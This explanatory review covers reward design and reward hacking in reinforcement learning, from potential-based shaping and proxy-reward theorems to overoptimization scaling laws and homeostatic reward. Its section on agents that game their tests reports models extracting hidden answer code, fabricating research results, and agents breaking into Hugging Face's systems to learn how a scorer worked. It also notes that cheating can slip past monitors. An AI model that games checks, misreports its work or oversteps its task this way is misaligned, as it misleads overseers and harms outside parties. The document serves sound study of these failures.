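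F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the usual discount factor. Let the bicycle's potential be minus its distance from the goal in meters, and leave out discounting. Riding from 100 meters away to 90 then earns 10, and riding back costs 10, so a full circle earns nothing. The faulty reward in effect paid the 10 without taking it back.

The general proof is short. Add up the extra rewards over n steps, discounting each one. The term γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on down the line, leaving

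γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

With a discount factor below 1, the first term shrinks toward zero as the agent keeps acting. The second depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that if a designer adds a reward without this form, then without further assumptions about the environment, the best policy for the new reward may be a poor one for the original.

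This guarantee applies to whatever reward the designer started with, including a bad one, and it doesn't ensure faster learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary shaping with potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. Potential-based shaping was much less sensitive to changes in the size of the added reward terms, which saves a designer some tuning.

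A designer who already knows the right policy can instead compute a reward that makes it easy to learn. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) does this with linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under constraints. The method searches for rewards under which the right action in every state beats the others by a fixed margin, even for an agent that gives very little weight to future rewards. On a small grid with a goal and a lava cell, the usual rewards are −0.04 per step, +1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. The method changed the step reward to −0.0223 and the goal reward to +0.6119. With these rewards, the agent took an average of 88,364 correct actions over 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 under the usual ones.

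### Rewarding a means as if it were the end

Designers often reward a useful intermediate state directly, without a potential. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage this can do in an environment with only three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching a waypoint, where the reward is −1. It can stay at the waypoint indefinitely or go on to the goal, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

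If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round lasts 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the other two. The agent earns 100 − 1 = 99 per round, or about 0.97 per step, and no policy can do better.

Now suppose the designer decides that the waypoint deserves some credit because it is on the way to the goal, and changes its reward from −1 to +5. Under the new reward, going around earns 105 per 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the waypoint earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays, and under the original reward it gets −1 per step forever, the worst possible result. Even a reward of +1 at the waypoint would be enough to cause this.

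Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for this environment. They define a proxy as conflating reward and value if it is a weighted average of the true reward and the value function, up to choice of scale and zero point. The value function already includes the rewards a state leads to later. If the weight on value stays above some fixed minimum, however small, then a large enough M and a small enough ε make the agent that optimizes the proxy stay at the waypoint.

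Using the value function as the potential Φ is harmless, though. The agent gains reward when it arrives at the waypoint and loses that gain when it leaves for somewhere worse. Without discounting, it earns nothing extra by staying. The problem arises when the agent is rewarded for a promising position at every step it spends there.

Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect real rewards to fit their definition of conflation only loosely. They identify two features that make other environments vulnerable to the same problem. The agent can rarely revisit states with high reward, but it can easily revisit states that are valuable only for what they lead to. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both features. Researchers trained an agent there on a reward learned from human feedback, and the agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.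 People tend to prefer a clip that ends in a promising position, and a standard method of learning rewards from such choices treats that promise as reward.

### An audit of driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) studied how common these mistakes are in published work by examining the reward functions in 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. They included every such paper they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from specialist ones. For ten of the papers, they tried to reconstruct the full reward and task description, usually by writing to the researchers.

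Driving is hard to score with a single number. A good trip depends on making progress, avoiding collisions, obeying the law, saving fuel, comfort and the effects on everyone nearby, and passengers, manufacturers and pedestrians would weigh these differently. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward function fits the interests of such groups. They also note that the standard textbook on reinforcement learning has just four paragraphs on designing a reward when no performance measure exists.

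They devised eight checks, and most of the rewards failed each of the first three. The first check is for unsafe shaping. By their count, 13 of the 19 papers shaped the reward, and two more arguably did. Researchers had rewarded cars for staying near the center of the lane, keeping away from other vehicles, and steering straight at all times. One reward penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgment because none of these tasks has an agreed true reward, though it is hard to argue that anyone wants a car to steer straight for its own sake.

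The second check compares pairs of trips. If nearly everyone agrees that one trip is better, it should have the higher return.

The third uses gambles, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Suppose a completed trip earns 10, a crash earns −100 and staying parked earns 0. If p is the probability of a crash, the expected reward for driving is 10(1 − p) − 100p, which is positive whenever p is below 1 in 11. A car that maximized this reward would therefore set out with a 9 percent chance of crashing, even though a penalty of 100 looks severe.

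Knox and colleagues also warn against trial and error, in which designers tune a reward until the agent performs better, because the tuning has consequences that nobody examines. They advise designers to use their observations of the agent only to measure outcomes more accurately or to adjust a separate shaping reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* with computer experiments and a study of experts at work. In both, they found rewards that designers had overfitted to one learning algorithm, as one would expect from the bird experiments. They also found that experts tend to score each situation by how good it seems, although the algorithm maximizes a sum over time. In the hungry-thirsty world, for example, being free of thirst is good, but a generous reward for it on every step would keep the agent at the water.

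### Language models as reward designers

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models for the trial and error in reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by a team from the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and its fellows program, compares these methods in a common framework called BIRD, the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design.

The methods all repeat the same steps. A language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. The system checks that the programs run and trains an agent on each. It then evaluates the agents, keeps the best reward or several good ones, and gives the model feedback for writing the next batch. In one run of a method called Eureka, the task was to make a robot arm press a button. The model wrote eight rewards in the first round.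 The agent trained on the best reward succeeded 89 percent of the time, while the agent trained on the worst never succeeded, so the model revised the best reward.

Some methods rank candidate reward functions by the benchmark's own measures of success. Others instead use a model that can interpret images to judge frames from a video of the agent. Formally, both are solving the optimal reward problem, using a language model in place of an exhaustive search.

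The researchers compared six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Most methods trained 40 agents per search, and Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. REvolve, which keeps several populations of reward functions and recombines them, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The other methods were hard to tell apart. The researchers also tested 30 design choices separately, such as including tips on reward design in the prompt, and only four clearly helped. One was to keep the version of the agent from the point in training when it earned the most reward. They then built two new methods by adding five simple choices to an existing one, and these ranked first and second overall.

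The benchmarks come with handwritten rewards, which the language model never saw. On Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, successive revisions generally didn't bring the model's rewards closer to the handwritten ones. In 40 combinations of method and task, the distance from the handwritten reward fell significantly in one case and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the handwritten one didn't produce better agents either. This fits what Singh and colleagues found in their small grid, where the best reward for training an agent differed from the measure of its success.

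### Do the scores match what people see?

All of this depends on the fitness measure. To test it, two members of the team rated 257 video clips of trained agents without knowing which method produced them. They rated how fully the agent completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behavior was, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected someone to do the task. The correlation below compares how the completion ratings and the benchmark scores rank the clips, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Scores and ratings both run from 0 to 1.

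| Benchmark | Type of task | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-World | Robot arm at a table | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Simple simulated bodies | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | Helping a patient | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | Walking and crawling | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations probably have different causes. On Assistax, the human ratings were higher than the benchmark's. Success requires the tool to touch the patient with suitable force, but the raters often couldn't see whether it touched the patient at all, so the benchmark's ratings may well have been more accurate.

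Human raters gave much lower ratings on HumanoidBench, apparently because of a flaw in the benchmark. Its reward for walking combines upright posture, a forward speed near 1 meter per second and low effort. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the available reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with the simulated humanoids flailing frantically. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the team wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards.

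The study is small, and both raters also wrote the paper. HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks, and the uncertainty on the Assistax correlation runs from 0 to 0.76. The finding about the nine policies doesn't depend on precise statistics, though, because few people would call hopping backward walking. The problem also goes beyond style. An agent that scored well for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram load and enough to cause severe pain.

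Designers could fix this by adding naturalness to the fitness measure, but people agree less about naturalness than about completion. The correlation between the two raters was 0.54 for naturalness and 0.83 for completion. A model used as the judge was least accurate on the highest-scoring policies, which are the ones a search most needs to compare. On those policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human ratings. The team expects better search to widen the gap between scores and natural behavior unless the objective or the feedback includes naturalness.

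### Treating the written reward as evidence

In the work described so far, the agent assumes that its reward function is correct. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent instead treat the reward as evidence about what the designer wants, because the designer wrote it with certain environments in mind and checked that it worked there. The agent should expect it to be less reliable in other kinds of environment.

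They describe a reward by a list of weights on features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let v be the weights that the designer wrote and w the weights that would express the true objective. The agent assumes that the designer was more likely to write v if v leads to good behavior in the training environments by the standard of w. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence,

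P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to," and P(w) is how plausible the agent found w beforehand. φ(v) lists the average feature totals of an agent that optimizes v in the training environments, so w·φ(v) is the true return of that behavior. β measures how reliably the designer picks good rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over every reward the designer could have written.

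In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", a designer wants a robot to reach a target, preferably along dirt paths instead of across grass. The training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, and the designer doesn't think of lava, which the robot later meets on a new map. No policy crossed lava in training, so the weight on lava cancels out of the formula the robot uses to infer what the designer wanted. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore stay as they were before it received the reward, and it doesn't treat the designer's omission as evidence that lava is good or bad.

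The robot still has to choose a route. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the short route takes four steps, two of them on lava, and the detour takes eight. Under the written reward, the short route scores −4 and the detour −8. Now suppose the robot thinks there is a 10 percent chance that each lava step lowers the reward by a further 10. The short route then averages −4 − 0.1 × 20 = −6, which still beats the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of plausible reward functions and choose the plan whose worst result across the sample is best. The short route could score −24, so the robot takes the detour.

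This caution applies to anything new, so a robot that had never seen a bridge would avoid bridges too. The robot also needs features that distinguish lava from dirt. Computing Z(w) exactly would require finding the best behavior for every reward the designer might have written, so in practice one has to approximate it.

The assumption about the designer is harder to fix. Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well in the environments the designer had in mind, so it helps mainly when problems first appear in a new environment. But OpenAI's boat learned to stay in the lagoon on the same course where it trained, and the humanoids flailed in the simulator their reward was written for. An agent using inverse reward design would treat that behavior as evidence of what its designers wanted.

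## What happens when a proxy reward is optimized hard?

A reward that works well for a half-trained agent can stop working once the agent gets better at earning it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites several experiments that compare the proxy return with the true return, which is the return under a reward that fully captures the designer's objective. The two rise together for a while, and then the true return collapses while the proxy return keeps rising. In one cited study, researchers wrote proxy rewards for nine settings, and optimizing the proxy led to reward hacking in five.

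### A formal definition

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J_proxy(π) be the average return of policy π under the proxy, and J_true(π) its average return under the true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

So switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

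Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the owner instead rewards the attic and the bedroom, at 1 each, the proxy is not hackable, because no set of clean rooms earns more proxy reward than another while being worth less to the owner.

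| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen only | 0 | 1 |
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 |
| All three rooms | 2 | 3 |
| All three rooms with probability 1/6, otherwise nothing | 0.33 | 0.5 |

In the first six rows, a higher proxy return never comes with a lower true return. The bedroom counts the same as the attic, so these rows cover every fixed choice of rooms, and the proxy is unhackable for those choices. But if a robot switches from cleaning only the kitchen to the behavior in the last row, its proxy return rises from 0 to 0.33 while its true return falls from 1 to 0.5.

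Skalse and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can use any policy, including randomized ones. They prove that in every such environment, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

The proof is short for agents that can pick a policy at random at the start and then follow it throughout. In the example, cleaning everything has the highest return under both rewards and cleaning nothing has the lowest, so choosing randomly between these two policies can produce any return in between. Cleaning only the kitchen has the same true return as cleaning everything with probability 1/3, and the same proxy return as cleaning everything with probability 0. Cleaning everything with any probability between 0 and 1/3, such as 1/6, and nothing otherwise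 therefore has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than cleaning only the kitchen. Ruling out such conflicts would require the two probabilities to be equal for every policy, and then the two rewards would rank all policies identically. A geometric argument extends the result to agents whose action probabilities depend only on the current state.

The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, or only policies that randomize very little. But if the list of policies is finite, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

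### Hackable does not mean hacked

The conflict in the table is harmless in practice. A robot that keeps raising its proxy return will eventually clean both the attic and the bedroom, which is worth at least 2 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy for washing dishes as hackable if some policy neglects the dishes but solves climate change, although no robot would find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

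*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, proposes a definition with a threshold. It starts from a reference policy, such as the agent's behavior before training, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if

J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(reference policy)

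Suppose the cleaning robot's initial policy cleans each room with probability 1/2, for a true return of 1.5. Under the second definition, a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because a robot that cleans the attic and stops has a perfect proxy return and a true return of 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because every policy that maximizes it has a true return of at least 2. This definition is closer to a designer's worry that training will make the agent worse. It also makes hackability depend on the initial policy.

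### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

Neither definition shows how likely training is to end badly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions under which it always does. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but the agent's reward includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so raising one uses some of it and lowering one frees some. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

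Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the agent could lower one of these attributes further, use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the reward includes, and get a higher reward.

One example of the model is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

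Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As it raises revenue and engagement, the two attributes it is rewarded for, the other two fall. When all four reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. But the reward is only 10, and the system can raise it further. If no attribute can fall below 0, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for the other two, a total of about 14.1, which is less than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that rewarding any other pair of the four attributes also eventually led to a loss.

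By the second theorem, continued optimization eventually pushes the total value below any given level if each attribute brings less and less value per unit of resource as it grows, and at least one attribute missing from the reward can fall far enough.

The result depends heavily on goals competing for a limited resource. If the system could raise revenue without taking attention from anything else, nothing would push well-being down. Recommendation fits the model fairly well because attention is limited, but not every goal competes with every other. The model also assumes that the agent optimizes one fixed reward indefinitely.

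The recommendation system does produce revenue and engagement, whereas the CoastRunners boat never finished the race. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman (2019) follows earlier work in calling failures like the recommendation system's negative side effects. He reserves the term "reward hacking" for high scores that don't achieve the goal, as when a robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up learns to make new messes. Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking covers both kinds of failure.

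### Measuring overoptimization

Language models gave researchers a way to measure how a proxy fails as optimization increases. To train a chatbot on human feedback, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and use its scores as the reward. Checking the chatbot against real people at every stage would be expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized against a smaller model and tracked the gold score.

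They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chatbot's output probabilities have moved from where they started. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it curves downward later. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, where it equals 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and returns to zero at d = 4. Reaching the peak takes about 150 answers per question, and returning to zero would take about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held up to n = 60,000.

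They suggest a different cause for each coefficient, the first being noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, and both follow a bell curve, only half of any apparent gain is real. Such noise slows the rise in the gold score but can't make it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

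Larger reward models and more data both improved the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A common safeguard is to penalize the chatbot for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

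Some later methods train the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov and colleagues, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments of which answer was better replace the gold score.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average gain over the starting chatbot is at most

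σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. At best, the comparisons identify the top answer among those 2M, whose quality improves very slowly as the pool grows. With p = 1, the limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37 percent.

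Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M, but a plain logarithm fit almost as well. For the smallest proxy, the square-root formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation and the plain logarithm 99.0 percent. With noisy labels, the plain logarithm did slightly better. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the broader finding that returns from more data diminish quickly. They have not tested the relationship on human preferences or by training a chatbot on the proxy.

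All these curves describe models that came to exploit a reward model's errors unintentionally. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the formulas might not hold for models that were.

### Agents that game their tests

Language models now work as agents that write and run code for hours, and their success is often measured with automated tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. A time horizon of two hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some runs, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

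METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and leaving those runs out gave about 71, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. An agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out discards data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains.

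The test suite was already near the limit of what it could measure. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR doesn't believe the model is far ahead of its competitors. The higher figures are therefore poor evidence of ability, but they show how much a score can depend on a decision about what counts as success.

METR used these scores to measure the model, not to train it, so they were not rewards. They were still proxies, because METR wanted to know what the model could do and the tests checked only whether its output passed. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but it also acknowledges cheating in its own system card for GPT-5.6, which R&D World quotes as reporting "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

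A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. METR inferred this aim from a short investigation, in which three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. If that is right, the scorer itself had become a target, and the agents went well outside their assigned task to learn about it.

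Tests can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had widely used to compare models. Of the 138 audited problems, which models often failed, at least 59.4 percent (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the other problems, which models failed less often. OpenAI's 2026 audit of another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, also found tests that reject correct work.

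The two errors are worse together. If a test rejects a correct program and accepts one that merely exploits the test, it ranks the exploit above the correct program, which is the kind of pair in Skalse and colleagues' definition. An agent trained on such a test would earn nothing for solving the problem properly. Fixing one error can also make the other worse, because a stricter test may block more exploits but reject more correct but unusual solutions.

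### Can designers keep the gap manageable?

Designers can work with a hackable proxy if they can catch problems in time. They can improve the tests, monitor the agent and revise the reward as the agent learns. Skalse and colleagues themselves observed in 2022 that, with some care, people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. They recommended training a policy on learned rewards in a controlled setting and checking it before deployment.

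Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also supports revising the reward. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement were the right things to reward at the start, because the system had so little of both. The designers didn't need to stop or change the reward until all four numbers reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can guarantee improvement if each new reward covers the attributes that currently bring the most value per unit of resource. The guarantee requires that the system doesn't waste resources, that it changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and that people remain able to change its reward.

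Chatbot developers can periodically collect new human feedback and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from 50 to 100. They derived this from their formula, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round, and did not test it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining on new feedback slowed overoptimization, but each round helped less than the last. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also found diminishing returns for robot rewards, probably because later revisions mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms.

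Monitoring has had some success. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning, and METR caught enough cheating to see that its measurement was unreliable. But METR could count only the cheating it detected. If developers use a monitor during training, the reward becomes the test score minus a penalty for the cheating the monitor detects. That is a better proxy than the test score alone, but an agent can still raise it by cheating in ways the monitor misses.

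All these remedies require a check on the agent that is more reliable than the proxy. Gao and colleagues could see where the gold score peaked because they had the gold model, but a developer without one has to ask people. That is practical when a person can judge an answer in a minute. When a task takes a skilled person several weeks, properly checking a single result could take days. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to rely on automated tests for these long tasks, even though they have the fewest good tests for them.

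## How do organisms tell success from failure without a designer?

When an agent's work takes days to check, its designers may not find out whether it succeeded. A rat that finds food usually gets feedback sooner, because eating changes its body and its body responds. In the 1920s, the American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word homeostasis for the processes that keep variables such as body temperature and blood sugar within the range an organism needs to survive.

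### Feedback and the homeostat

A thermostat is a simple model of homeostasis. It measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a set temperature, such as 20 degrees, and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. This is negative feedback, in which an error triggers an action that reduces the error. The heating switches off when the room reaches 20 degrees. The score in CoastRunners had no such stopping point, because the boat could always earn more points by hitting another target.

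In 1948, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that had to find the right response itself, unlike a thermostat, which has it built in. The homeostat had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position controlled the current that the unit sent to the others. Under some electrical settings the magnets settled near the center, and under others they swung away. When a magnet swung too far, a switch gave its unit new settings at random, and kept doing so until the magnets returned to the center and stayed there. If Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the machine searched again and could find settings that worked with the change.

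The homeostat registers only whether each magnet is in range, so it can't distinguish a near miss from a bad one. The settings it has already tried don't affect which one it tries next. Suppose random settings put each variable in range with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Getting four variables in range together would take about 16 tries on average, but getting 20 in range would take about a million. An animal that searched for food this way would starve, so animals need a signal that also registers improvement.

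### From drive to reward

Feedback control models explained why a hungry animal eats, but not how it learns to find food in a changing world. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) therefore combined them with reinforcement learning, which explained the learning but not what makes food rewarding.

Their model describes the body by a list of internal variables, h₁, h₂ and so on, each with a set point, h₁*, h₂* and so on. The drive D measures how far the whole list is from its set points:

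D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(now) − D(next)

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in the 1940s that animals act to reduce their drives. Keramati and Gutkin added the formula and fed its output to a standard learning algorithm.

The exponents n and m control the shape of the drive. If n = 4 and m = 2, and only one variable is off its set point, the drive is the square of that variable's deviation. Suppose an animal is three units short of food and eats four units, one at a time.

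| Unit eaten | Deviation before and after | Drive before and after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3 short, then 2 short | 9, then 4 | 5 |
| Second | 2 short, then 1 short | 4, then 1 | 3 |
| Third | 1 short, then at the set point | 1, then 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | At the set point, then 1 over | 0, then 1 | −1 |

The food is the same each time, but its reward shrinks and then becomes a punishment. The shrinking depends on the shape of the drive. If the drive were simply the distance from the set point, each of the first three units would give a reward of 1.

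The reward for eating also depends on the animal's other needs. If the animal is also three units short of water, its drive is √(3⁴ + 3⁴), or about 12.7. Eating one unit of food lowers the drive to √(2⁴ + 3⁴), or about 9.8, so thirst has reduced the reward from 5 to 2.9. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs compete in this way, including a finding that a shortage of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

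The formula also makes the animal cautious. For an animal two units short of food, one guaranteed unit gives a reward of 3. A coin toss between two units and nothing gives a reward of 4 or 0, which averages 2, so the animal prefers the guaranteed unit.

Rats behave roughly as the formula predicts. In experiments where each new reward requires more lever presses than the last, they keep pressing longer for larger rewards and when they are hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin chose exponents that would produce these patterns, so the match is only modest support. But the formula covers all of these patterns at once, whereas earlier models that multiplied the reward by the level of deprivation could not account for caution or competition between needs.

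### Seeking reward and staying stable

The main theorem is that an animal that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points. More exactly, when the discount factor is below 1, the behavior that maximizes the discounted sum of rewards also minimizes the discounted sum of drives.

The proof takes a few lines. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. The total reward is

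(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears twice, as −D₁ in the first reward and as γD₁ in the second, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. The same happens with each later drive, so

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it can raise the total only by lowering the sum in the second pair of brackets. The total also can't exceed D₀. Keramati and Gutkin prove the theorem for paths that end at the set point, but the same algebra works for paths that never end, as long as the animal's drive stays bounded.

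Three ways of recovering from a deficit of 3 show what discounting does. The discount factor in the table is 0.9.

| Path of the deficit | Reward without discounting | Discounted reward | Discounted drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eat at once: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 9 | 8.51 | 4.9 |
| Wait a step first: 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 9 | 7.66 | 13.4 |
| Get hungrier first: 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 9 | 6.19 | 28.1 |

Without discounting, the three paths give the same total reward, because when the animal returns to the set point it regains whatever reward it lost by moving away. It would have no reason to avoid starving nearly to death before its next meal. With discounting, earlier rewards count for more, and ranking the paths by reward gives the same order as ranking them by drive.

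Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, mention a connection between homeostatic reward and reward shaping. If the potential in Ng and colleagues' shaping formula is the negative of the drive D, the extra reward is D(now) − γD(next). The homeostatic reward equals this extra reward minus (1 − γ)D(next). Since the shaping part doesn't affect which behavior is best, the animal in effect receives a small penalty at every step in proportion to its drive. When γ = 1, the penalty is zero and only the shaping part remains.

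Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this explains why animals discount future rewards. But the theorem shows only that an animal with this particular reward has to discount. If the reward at each step were simply −D, the animal would keep its deviations small without any discounting. Discounting can also leave an animal unprepared for distant dangers. At γ = 0.9, a deviation 50 steps away counts for only half a percent of its size, so an animal could maximize its reward and still fail to avoid a famine. The theorem establishes that two goals coincide, but experiments would have to show whether animals pursue either of them.

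### Water by mouth and water by tube

One of those experiments separated the reward of drinking from its effect on the body. In a 1969 study, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water instead. One group received the water by mouth and the other through a tube into the stomach. The first group switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then slowed down. The second group never switched, although the water would have relieved its thirst just as well.

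Keramati and Gutkin reconcile this result with the theory that reward is a reduction in drive. They propose that the brain estimates from taste and texture how much a mouthful will reduce the drive, and uses that estimate as the reward before digestion. Water that bypasses the mouth has an estimated effect of zero, so the animal doesn't learn to work for it. The body's state still changes with the amount of water it actually receives, which explains why the animals stopped at the same total amount when the experimenter divided the water between mouth and tube in different proportions.

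In a simulation, the model reproduced the rise and fall in pecking. Pecking rises because the bird learns that the yellow key works, and falls because its thirst disappears. A standard reinforcement learning model explains only the rise, and a standard feedback model explains only the fall.

An animal that learns from the taste of food uses taste to estimate what the food will do to its body, and the theorem holds only if these estimates are right on average. A thirsty or hungry animal will also work for water sweetened with saccharin, even though saccharin contains no calories.

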